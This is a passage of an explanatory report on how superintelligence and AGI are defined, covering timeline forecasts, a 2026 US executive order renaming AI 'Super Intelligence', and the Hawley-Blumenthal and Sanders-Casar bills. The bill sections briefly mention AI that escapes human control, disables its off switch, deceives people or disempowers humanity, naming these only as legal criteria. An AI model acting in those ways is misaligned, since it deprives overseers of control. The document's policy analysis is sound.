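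| Amodei | By 2027 | AI beats people "in almost everything" | Which people, and by how much |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | End of 2026 | AGI | What counts as AGI |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | About 50% by 2030 | AGI | What counts as AGI |

Altman's September 2025 remarks and Amodei's date come from *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The dates from Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), as does Suleyman's February date. TechBullion is a weak source because the same article gives 2040 as the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the published figure is 2047.

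Altman's three dates refer to three different events, so they are not revisions of one forecast. He said that AI making discoveries people cannot make on their own would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". One discovery in a single field might be enough to meet that description. His Delhi remark was about the total capacity of data centres, which can grow without any improvement in the models.

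Suleyman gave the fullest definition in the table, on the Decoder podcast, but he gave no year. His forecast would be right if superintelligence arrived in 2027, and if it arrived in 2035 he could still defend it by arguing that nine years is a short time in the history of technology. Musk's forecast is easier to check because less than four weeks of 2026 remain, but the result also depends on what he will accept as AGI. Hassabis is the only person in the table who gave a probability for his date.

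### Why a stricter definition cannot give an earlier date

Some of these definitions are stricter versions of others. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a superintelligence must be far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, while an expert-dominating AI only has to equal them. Any superintelligence is therefore also an expert-dominating AI, so the probability of superintelligence by any date cannot be higher than the probability of an expert-dominating AI by that date. Lifland gives the expert-dominating AI an even chance by January 2035, so he can give superintelligence at most an even chance by then.

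The same rule applies to median dates, so when one definition implies another, the stricter one must have the same median date or a later one. The researchers' dates for tasks and occupations break this rule. This can happen in a survey without anyone being irrational, because different people may have answered the two questions. But the two combined forecasts cannot both be right if everyone took the words literally.

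Metaculus has a similar problem. In October 2025, forecasters answering *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) expected 32.6 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding this to October 2027, the site's date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, two years before the site's July 2032 date for a general AI system. This comparison is approximate, because it adds medians and the forecasts come from slightly different groups and months. Still, it is hard to see how a machine could be superintelligent without being general, unless the criteria for "general" include a skill that a superintelligence might not have learned.

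Forecasts that use different definitions also cannot be meaningfully averaged. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of an expert-dominating AI by 2035 and another gives a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2035. The average, 35%, is not anyone's probability for either event. The two might agree completely if they answered the same question, but the average would hide that. Averaging years has the same problem. The midpoint between 2047 and 2116 is about 2081, a year that no group of researchers forecast for any event.

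Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and combined the answers. This gave a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If he is right, combining them is sensible because it reduces the effect of either wording. But if the people who answered about occupations were predicting when companies would adopt the machines, the 2073 figure mixes two different events. Whether to combine the answers depends on what respondents meant, which statistics cannot settle.

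Many definitions can't be ranked from less to more demanding. A vastly superhuman machine would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI if its developer kept it private, or if it cost six times as much to run as a person. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could therefore arrive before the panel's date of 2050. Altman's comparison of data centres with people can't be ranked against the other definitions either, because it sets no level of ability for any one system. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of older forecasts, handles this well by setting out how the definitions relate before combining their dates. It notes, for example, that AI could transform the economy by complementing people on some tasks, while "human-level machine intelligence" requires it to beat them at everything.

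Ranking definitions by the ability they require can also show that a disagreement is larger than it looks. Kokotajlo's date of December 2030 is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, even though his milestone requires more ability, since matching the top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panel would probably have given his milestone a date later than 2050. The panel's own milestone also limits cost and requires the AI to be on sale. Those conditions push its date back, but the price of a given level of AI has been falling so fast that they are unlikely to explain much of the twenty years. Most of the gap is a real disagreement about the speed of progress, or about whether governments will interfere.

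### A forecast that has already come true

If a forecasting site used Suleyman's April wording and asked when AI models would be capable of delivering product value for millions of enterprises, the answer would be "now", and no future discovery could change it. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in December 2025, and businesses do not spend that much on models that have no value to them.

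People who take superintelligence to mean useful business software could distort a group forecast. The median of Sentinel's five dates is 2031. If six such people joined the group and answered 2026, the median of all eleven dates would be 2026. The forecast would move five years earlier even though none of the original forecasters had changed their minds and no model had improved.

A product-value definition would leave something to predict if its threshold were high enough. The AI Futures Project has tried this kind of forecast, using revenue as a sign of ability. AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight but notes that earlier fast-growing industries all levelled off, and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond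 to AGI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of for research. A forecast with a dollar threshold is easy to check, but it is a forecast of sales rather than ability.

### How precise a forecast has to be

A reader asked Sentinel to adopt the AI Futures Project's more concrete threshold for superintelligence. Sentinel replied that it did not make sense to "sweat the operationalization much" for a periodical. The reader answered that their own date for superintelligence could be a few years or a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

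The date someone gives for a loosely understood milestone can indicate how much AI progress they expect over the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on AI benchmarks. The date is only a partial guide, because someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still give a late date if they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

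Definitions also matter less if the milestones come close together. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. If he is right, confusing the two will usually cause an error of a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when either will arrive. But he left a 40% chance of a longer gap, and the people who most need the forecast are often planning for a particular event. A government preparing for machines it cannot control would waste several years of effort if it used a date for automated coding, and would be much too late if it used a date for full automation of every occupation.

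"Superintelligence by about 2030" is good enough for casual conversation, where it shows that the speaker expects very rapid change, but not for a bet, a budget or a law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of turning a vague hope into a forecast. To judge whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed, its author asked an AI forecasting program whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The program gave a 7% chance, with the caveat that the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence is also hard to test.

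Suleyman's June definition could become a checkable forecast if he made it more specific. He would have to list the tasks and say whether "people" means typical workers or the best ones. He would have to replace "dramatically" with a number, such as the AI Futures Project's factor of two, and specify a scale. He would also have to give a year and a probability, say whether he assumes that governments will not intervene, and have somebody outside Microsoft judge the result. For its own question, the Forecasting Research Institute let a majority of its panel decide the result, which is easier than running a test but means the date partly depends on when experts will be persuaded.

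People who report a forecast also need to make clear whose it is and whether it gives a median or a most likely year. When the AI Futures Project published its new model, The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers compared the year the group had once considered most likely with a result calculated from median values. Some also presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project said these articles gave a wrong impression of how its view had changed. Kokotajlo's median when AI 2027 came out was 2028, not 2027.

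A precisely worded forecast can still be wrong, but people can measure the error. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared AI 2027's predictions with later events and estimated that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast.

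## The US government: "Super Intelligence" as the official name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The order gives the new name the same legal meaning as the old one, so it covers even simple AI such as spam filters. Agencies have mostly adopted the term but still mix it with "AI". California has told its agencies to keep the old name, and technology companies are split. The order also called for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, a period that ended on November 28.

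### How "artificial" became "super"

Trump had objected to the word "artificial" for more than a year. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea of a new name to July 2025, when Trump launched his AI Action Plan, said he couldn't stand the name and called the technology "pure genius". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On September 19, 2026, he opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, whose options included "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". None of these is a technical term, which suggests that Trump wanted a more flattering adjective rather than to borrow Bostrom's concept.

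Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the official name was now "Super Intelligence", and that he hoped the rest of the world would use it too. A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to replace "AI" in their documents and positions.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the new term the next day at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), he argued that governments should avoid new international institutions that could hold back innovation. In 2023, OpenAI's founders had proposed an international inspection body for superintelligence but wanted weaker systems left alone. That proposal depends on having separate names for the two groups, but the new term covers both.

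### What agencies must do

*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (Executive Order 14434, 2026) requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Trump signed the order hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders joined him for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times.

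The order also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but it defines neither phrase. An official can presumably answer a letter that uses the term "artificial intelligence", but it is less clear whether the reply may quote the term.

Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. The president cannot amend a statute by order, so federal laws still refer to "artificial intelligence". For years, federal officials will write "Super Intelligence" while applying laws and contracts that use the older term. The order does not cover private companies, state governments or Congress, and nobody can use it to sue the government.

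Wiley's lawyers expected the new term to spread to solicitations, guidance and procurement documents. They warned of complications if federal language diverges from international industry standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. For example, a supplier that sells the same program to a federal agency and to California may need a contract clause stating that "SI" in one document means "AI" in the other.

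The abbreviation "SI" conflicts with existing usage at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary AI standards and has announced that it is updating its communications. NIST already uses "SI" for the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

### Why a spam filter counts

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That section, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives that people have defined. Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive its environment, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to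 work out options.

A simple spam filter does all of this. Suppose staff at an office have marked which of their last 10,000 emails were spam, and the word "lottery" appeared in 200 of the spam messages and 6 of the others. When a new message containing "lottery" arrives, the filter calculates a 97% probability that it is spam (200 out of 206) and moves it to the junk folder.

The office set the objective of keeping unwanted mail out of people's inboxes. The filter perceives messages, and its table of word counts is a model it built automatically. The 97% is a prediction, moving the message is a decision, and the inbox is a virtual environment. A filter that only blocked addresses from a list someone had typed in would probably fall outside the definition, because it builds no model.

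The same test covers a program that recommends films, a bank's credit-scoring model, Microsoft's transcription software and the chess program Stockfish, which Google DeepMind researchers rated superhuman but narrow. None of these would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition. The statute does not compare AI with human ability and was not meant to. Congress wrote it to define a technology for research programmes and standards, and a broad definition suits that purpose.

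Trump's January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register (2025), also used the definition in section 9401(3), but for the term "artificial intelligence", so the two orders cover the same systems under different names. Wiley's lawyers also concluded that the September order changes federal terminology but not the legal scope.

The order's reasons for the change apply to far fewer systems than the new name does. Trump wrote that "today's frontier systems" do far more than automate separate parts of human intelligence, and that they help Americans achieve what was once impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. That may be a fair description of the models that can prove famous conjectures, but not of a spam filter. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence", although the definition covers programs that people have used for decades.

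### The definition still to come

Under the order, this definition is temporary. Kratsios had 60 days to send the president proposed legislation for a new federal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1", the passage about frontier systems. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, list the changes that other statutes would need, and recommend any further action by the president.

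The deadline fell on Saturday, November 28. The order requires Kratsios to submit the proposal to the president but does not require anyone to publish it, so an unpublished draft could exist. On December 6, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek report, still gave the existing statutory definition as the official meaning.

A definition based on section 1 would be narrower than the current one and closer to the original meaning of superintelligence. But it would leave spam filters and credit-scoring models without an official name, because agencies have just stopped using "AI" for them. If Kratsios keeps the present scope, the term will still cover all AI, and the sentence about capabilities will have no effect.

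The capabilities in section 1 would also be hard to turn into law. One is that the systems "amplify human ingenuity", which is also true of spreadsheets. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*, the White House wanted the definition to reflect a "continuously advancing technological frontier". If that means the best systems of the day, a model could qualify as Super Intelligence one year and not the next without changing. Bostrom avoided this problem for collective superintelligence by tying the threshold to the early twenty-first century.

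Only Congress can put whatever Kratsios proposes into statute. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On December 1 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI", except for a frontier language model that had met, or nearly met, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu cannot bind his colleagues. His exception reserves the term for very capable systems, which is roughly what section 1 of Trump's order would do if Kratsios took it literally.

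### The case for the new name

Trump's main argument is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He has a point, since the word can mean "imitation", as in artificial flowers, as well as "made by people", as in artificial light. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos made a similar argument on Fox News, comparing the term with artificial sweeteners and scents, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026).

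The second argument is that the old name is out of date. American scientists named the field seventy years ago, and Trump wrote in the order that today's systems "far exceed" what people imagined then. The recent results in mathematics support his claim. Guy Zidkia, head of the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new term recognises where the industry is already heading.

The definition can also be defended on practical grounds. Because the order relied on an existing statute, it avoided a gap in which some programme or contract might have lost its legal basis, and government lawyers already knew what the term covered. Inventing a test for superhuman ability in a few days would have been much worse, given how hard Google DeepMind's researchers found it to devise one.

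Both of Trump's arguments support dropping "artificial" more than adopting "super". "Machine intelligence", which Bostrom and many researchers already use, would have removed any suggestion that the intelligence is fake without making a claim about ability. If the name should change because frontier systems have outgrown it, the new name should apply only to those systems.

Experts who commented on the order mostly objected that the name exaggerates. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as saying that developers have every interest in calling their products super or hyper, but that it is "just marketing". Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the term overstates what AI can currently do and doubted that it would last as a general name.

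### Federal agencies and the task force

72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic and others, reports that by December the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security had mostly rewritten their websites, though the old name remained in places. The Pentagon had also renamed its digital and AI office, and Trump himself said "AI" in an October interview, according to the same article. The administration also launched a website called SI.gov, as Business Today's *Trump Administration's new website shifts AI narrative to 'Super Intelligence'* reported.

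Giella found both terms side by side in several places. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

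Officials have also corrected people in public for saying "AI." On November 13, after a telecommunications failure had grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be responsible. Mullin replied that "we call it 'SI' around here" and then said he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking.

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Business Today's *'No more AI'* reported that the group would help keep the United States ahead of other countries and consult companies, consumers, public-interest organisations and religious groups. Giella calls it the Super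 Intelligence Task Force and credits it with new corporate compliance guidance that the Justice Department published.

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an agreement, which he called morally binding, that concerned only the strongest AI systems. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, independent auditors, and a committee to oversee the people doing the checks. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that company representatives had met US officials to discuss the next steps, and that the committee was due to meet by January 31, 2027. The officials need a name for these systems, and "Super Intelligence" no longer distinguishes them because it now refers to all AI, including spam filters.

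Trump himself seemed to want such a distinction on December 4. He told reporters that the technology is not artificial but super, and that people had to be a little careful with it because "sometimes it might be too super". Bostrom and Amodei each have a separate name for the systems that call for special care.

### California's order

The day after Trump signed, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order directing California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, so they now deal with two governments that use different names for the same technology.

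The conflict is mostly harmless under the current federal definition because lawyers can treat the two terms as synonyms. It would matter more if Congress or a later president narrowed the meaning of Super Intelligence. A report on a company's "SI systems" might then cover only its most advanced models, while a report on its "AI systems" covered everything. Older federal documents would still use "SI" in the broad sense.

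### What companies call it

Trump wants the change to reach beyond the government. On October 8 he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "the enemy". As InfoCom noted, the White House has no legal power to make private companies change their vocabulary. Companies have responded in different ways.

Elon Musk announced he would rename SpaceX's AI division from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the term in an interview. Altman said OpenAI would keep its name and continue to talk a great deal about superintelligence, as it already did. His colleague Greg Brockman said "artificial intelligence" at the White House, with Trump present.

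The companies' third-quarter reports show the same split. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, which draws on CNBC's reporting, reports that Zuckerberg and Musk switched to the new term, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, used both. He said in a written statement that clients were deploying super intelligence in ways that transform how they operate, according to Dünya's *ABD'li teknoloji devlerinin gelirleri arttı* (2026). But he told analysts on the conference call that "Enterprise AI is entering its next phase" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*).

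Krishna's written statement, like Suleyman's April remark, describes AI products that businesses already use. The change creates a different confusion at Meta, where Zuckerberg had spent more than a year promising a personal superintelligence that did not exist yet. If he now also uses the word for the AI that Meta already runs, investors have to work out each time whether he means the goal or the existing products.

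On November 28, after the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream repeatedly said "artificial intelligence" on air, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that protects investors, would soon make the name "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Orwellian Effort To Force A 'Mandatory' AI Rebrand* reported that Bream went on saying "AI" the next day. Brit Hume, Fox News's chief political analyst, replied that Americans are free to use either name and no agency can make one compulsory.

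According to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the SEC can pressure listed companies by defining terms and telling them that a similar term might mislead investors. Its staff can also question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would require a formal process and an analysis of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. An appeals court decided in 2015 that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording, as 72news.ru noted.

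A mandatory term could itself also mislead investors. Suppose a small retailer has to write in its annual report that it "uses Super Intelligence to manage stock" because it bought a program that predicts sales. An investor who knows the word from Wang's essay or Bostrom's book would get a greatly exaggerated idea of the business. The SEC would be requiring the kind of overstatement it normally tries to prevent.

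### What a new name can change

Hindustan Times and Axios (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*) both described the renaming as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The opposition is mostly about problems that a new name won't change, such as electricity prices, jobs and noise from data centres. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

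Wording can still change how people answer questions, as the survey by Grace and colleagues showed with "tasks" and "occupations". But those two questions described different milestones, and changing only a label is a smaller intervention. A direct test would describe the same program, say one that reads X-rays, to two random groups, calling it AI for one and Super Intelligence for the other, and then ask how much they trusted it. If the Super Intelligence group trusted it more, the name would have given AI the better image the administration wanted, but some patients would also be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

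The name "Super Intelligence" is spreading slowly, even among Trump's allies. The Washington Post found that only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians had used the new term since the order, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (2026). When Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico, almost all of them used "Gulf of America". Senator Ted Cruz adopted that name but was still saying "AI" on a podcast in November. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, used both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" in a single post.

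One likely reason is that "Gulf of America" had no earlier meaning, whereas "superintelligence" had a well-known one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that current models are nowhere near what scientists mean by the word. The administration wants people to feel better about AI, but the new name has worse associations than the old one. A week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

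The midterm elections took place five weeks after the order. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Five weeks is too short to judge the effect of the new name, but the poll shows no sign that it had calmed voters.

### Every system, or every useful one

Trump's order and Suleyman's April wording both count ordinary software as "superintelligence", but they include different systems. For example, a spam filter that a student writes for her own email is Super Intelligence under the order, because the statutory definition depends only on the kind of program, but it isn't superintelligence under the April wording, because it delivers no value to any enterprise.

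Conversely, the April wording excludes a vastly superhuman machine that nobody sells, but the order includes it because the statute has no condition about sales. The statute covers any system that "can" serve human-defined objectives, so it would include even a machine that pursued its own aims and refused to follow instructions, provided it was able to follow them.

The order's definition therefore has an advantage for a safety rule, because it leaves out no dangerous machine, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous machines from harmless ones. A law that required "developers of Super Intelligence" to prove that they could shut their systems down would apply to the student as well as to OpenAI. Lawmakers would have to add a threshold of ability, and that threshold would determine which developers the law covered.

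The two meanings also differ in how long they last. Suleyman dropped his April wording within two months, but the order's definition stays in force until a president or Congress replaces it, and federal employees repeat it every day in letters, reports and web pages. Readers can sometimes tell the meanings apart by spelling, since the government writes "Super Intelligence" and the AI industry usually writes "superintelligence". The terms sound the same in speech, so a listener who hears an official say the country must win at superintelligence cannot tell whether the official means all of AI or a machine that surpasses everyone.

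### The four questions

The order's definition doesn't answer any of the first three questions, because it classifies programs by type rather than by how well they perform. The order's statement of purpose is closer to a capability definition, but it compares today's systems with what the field's founders expected, not with human ability.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
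| Executive order, legal definition | Nobody | Any, however narrow | None | Whether a program is AI under existing law |
| Executive order, statement of purpose | What people envisioned when the field got its name | Science, medicine and nearly every other domain | "Far exceed" | Ability, and opportunities for Americans |
| Lieu, December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated, but only frontier language models | A "high bar" | Ability |

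## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, and the definition a law needs

Since October 2025, more than 70,000 people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and two US bills have given it a legal definition. All three texts define it by ability, as Bostrom did, though the bills set a lower standard. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence permanently, repeated his demand on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026. To enforce a ban, prosecutors must prove in court that a particular system meets the definition, so most proposals also rely on something officials can measure earlier, such as the computing power used for training.

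### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports developing it. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Prince Harry also signed, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

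The call does not define superintelligence, but an introductory note describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is almost the same as Bostrom's definition. The main ambiguity is "all humans", which could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

The organisers contrast superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which they say may bring great health and prosperity. This lets them call for a ban on superintelligence without opposing AI in general, but only if readers know that the two are different.

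thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported that 64% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners' polls deserve some suspicion, but a later one points the same way. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, a Politico poll found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If pollsters ask about superintelligence again, some respondents may have learned from federal officials that the word means all AI, and the results will be hard to compare.

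Under the Statement, the ban would stay until people who want to build superintelligence have won over scientists and the public. The Statement is a petition and doesn't specify who would decide when that has happened, but a statute would have to.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A month before the Statement appeared, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the bill, AI is an artificial superintelligence if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

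- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second condition is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, because matching people is enough and "most" replaces "virtually all". The third condition makes danger part of the definition. A machine far smarter than everyone would not count if it could not alter itself. The definition also cannot be used to argue that superintelligence is dangerous, because any system that meets it is dangerous by definition.

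The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it would not ban superintelligence. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would report on whether AI was approaching superintelligence and suggest ways to prevent or manage it, which could include nationalisation.

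*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomed the bill as a way for the government to learn what is happening in AI. But testers might learn less than they hope about loss of control, because the bill counts any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss-of-control scenario. A chatbot that answers in English when its operator has told it to use French would fall in the same category as one that disables its off switch.

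### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed their definition in the weeks before they introduced their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary from early September 2026, used a standard like the Hawley-Blumenthal one, under which a system had to "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This standard would have covered most versions of AGI, and arguably some chatbots already on sale.

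The bill Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The earlier version required only that a system equal people. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. This criterion resembles the forum term "takeover-capable AI" and would be just as hard for a court to apply.

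The bill's ban extends beyond superintelligence. According to Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call names others, including the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

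Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on all systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

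Staff at leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers but will have too few seats to override a presidential veto.

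| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | "Significantly" | Ability |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Human performance, without saying whose | Most domains or tasks | None: "match or exceed" | Ability, autonomy and the risk of escaping control |
| Sanders-Casar summary, early September 2026 | Human performance, without saying whose | "A broad range" | None: "match or exceed" | Ability, or the power to disempower humanity |
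| Sanders-Casar bill, September 23, 2026 | Human performance, without saying whose | Most domains | None: "exceeds" | Ability, or the power to disempower humanity |

### An unsold mathematician

A hypothetical model surpasses every living mathematician and programmer and manages people about as well as an average supervisor. Its developer does not sell it and uses it only for internal research.

The model falls short of the Statement's description. Managing people takes planning, persuasion and judgement, and these are too large a part of human thinking to fall within the exception that "essentially all" allows. The signatories might still want to stop the developer from going further, but the prohibition they asked for would not cover this model.

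Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the same mediocre management skills count towards classifying the system as a superintelligence, because an average manager matches human performance. A superhuman programmer could plausibly modify itself, and if it could also work alone for weeks, its classification would depend on its performance in all the other fields. Even if it qualified, it would be legal. To show a violation, the government would only have to prove that the developer had exceeded 10^26 operations and refused to cooperate. The developer could reply that its model has no customers and that the bill covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A court might reject that, since a company's own research is also a business activity.

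The Sanders-Casar bill requires the model to exceed people in most domains, so its average management skills count against meeting the standard. Whether it meets the standard overall depends on who writes the list. If an examiner names ten domains, including mathematics and programming, the model may be ahead in only 20%. If the examiner lists 1,000 tasks and 600 involve calculation or code, it is ahead in at least 60%. Stan describes the bill's standard as "most domains or tasks", which would allow either method, and a company's expert witnesses would choose differently from the government's.

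Prosecutors could avoid arguing over whether a model is a superintelligence by using the bill's list of precursors. A model that outperforms every programmer and mathematician almost certainly has one of the listed traits, speeding up AI research a great deal, and the bill forbids using such a model internally as well as selling it. Prosecutors would have to prove that trait beyond reasonable doubt. Because the penalties cover recklessness, they would not have to show that the developer meant to break the law, only that it knowingly ran the risk.

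### The same ban with the newer meanings

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law against developing superintelligence and left the word undefined.

If judges used Suleyman's April wording, the law would forbid models that deliver product value for businesses. Microsoft would have to withdraw its transcription model, and hospitals, banks and software firms would lose the AI tools they pay for. The unsold AI mathematician would stay legal until a business bought it. A company could comply by using its most capable models only internally, where outsiders know least about them. If judges instead read the wording to cover every model capable of delivering value, the law would ban the mathematician and almost every other useful model.

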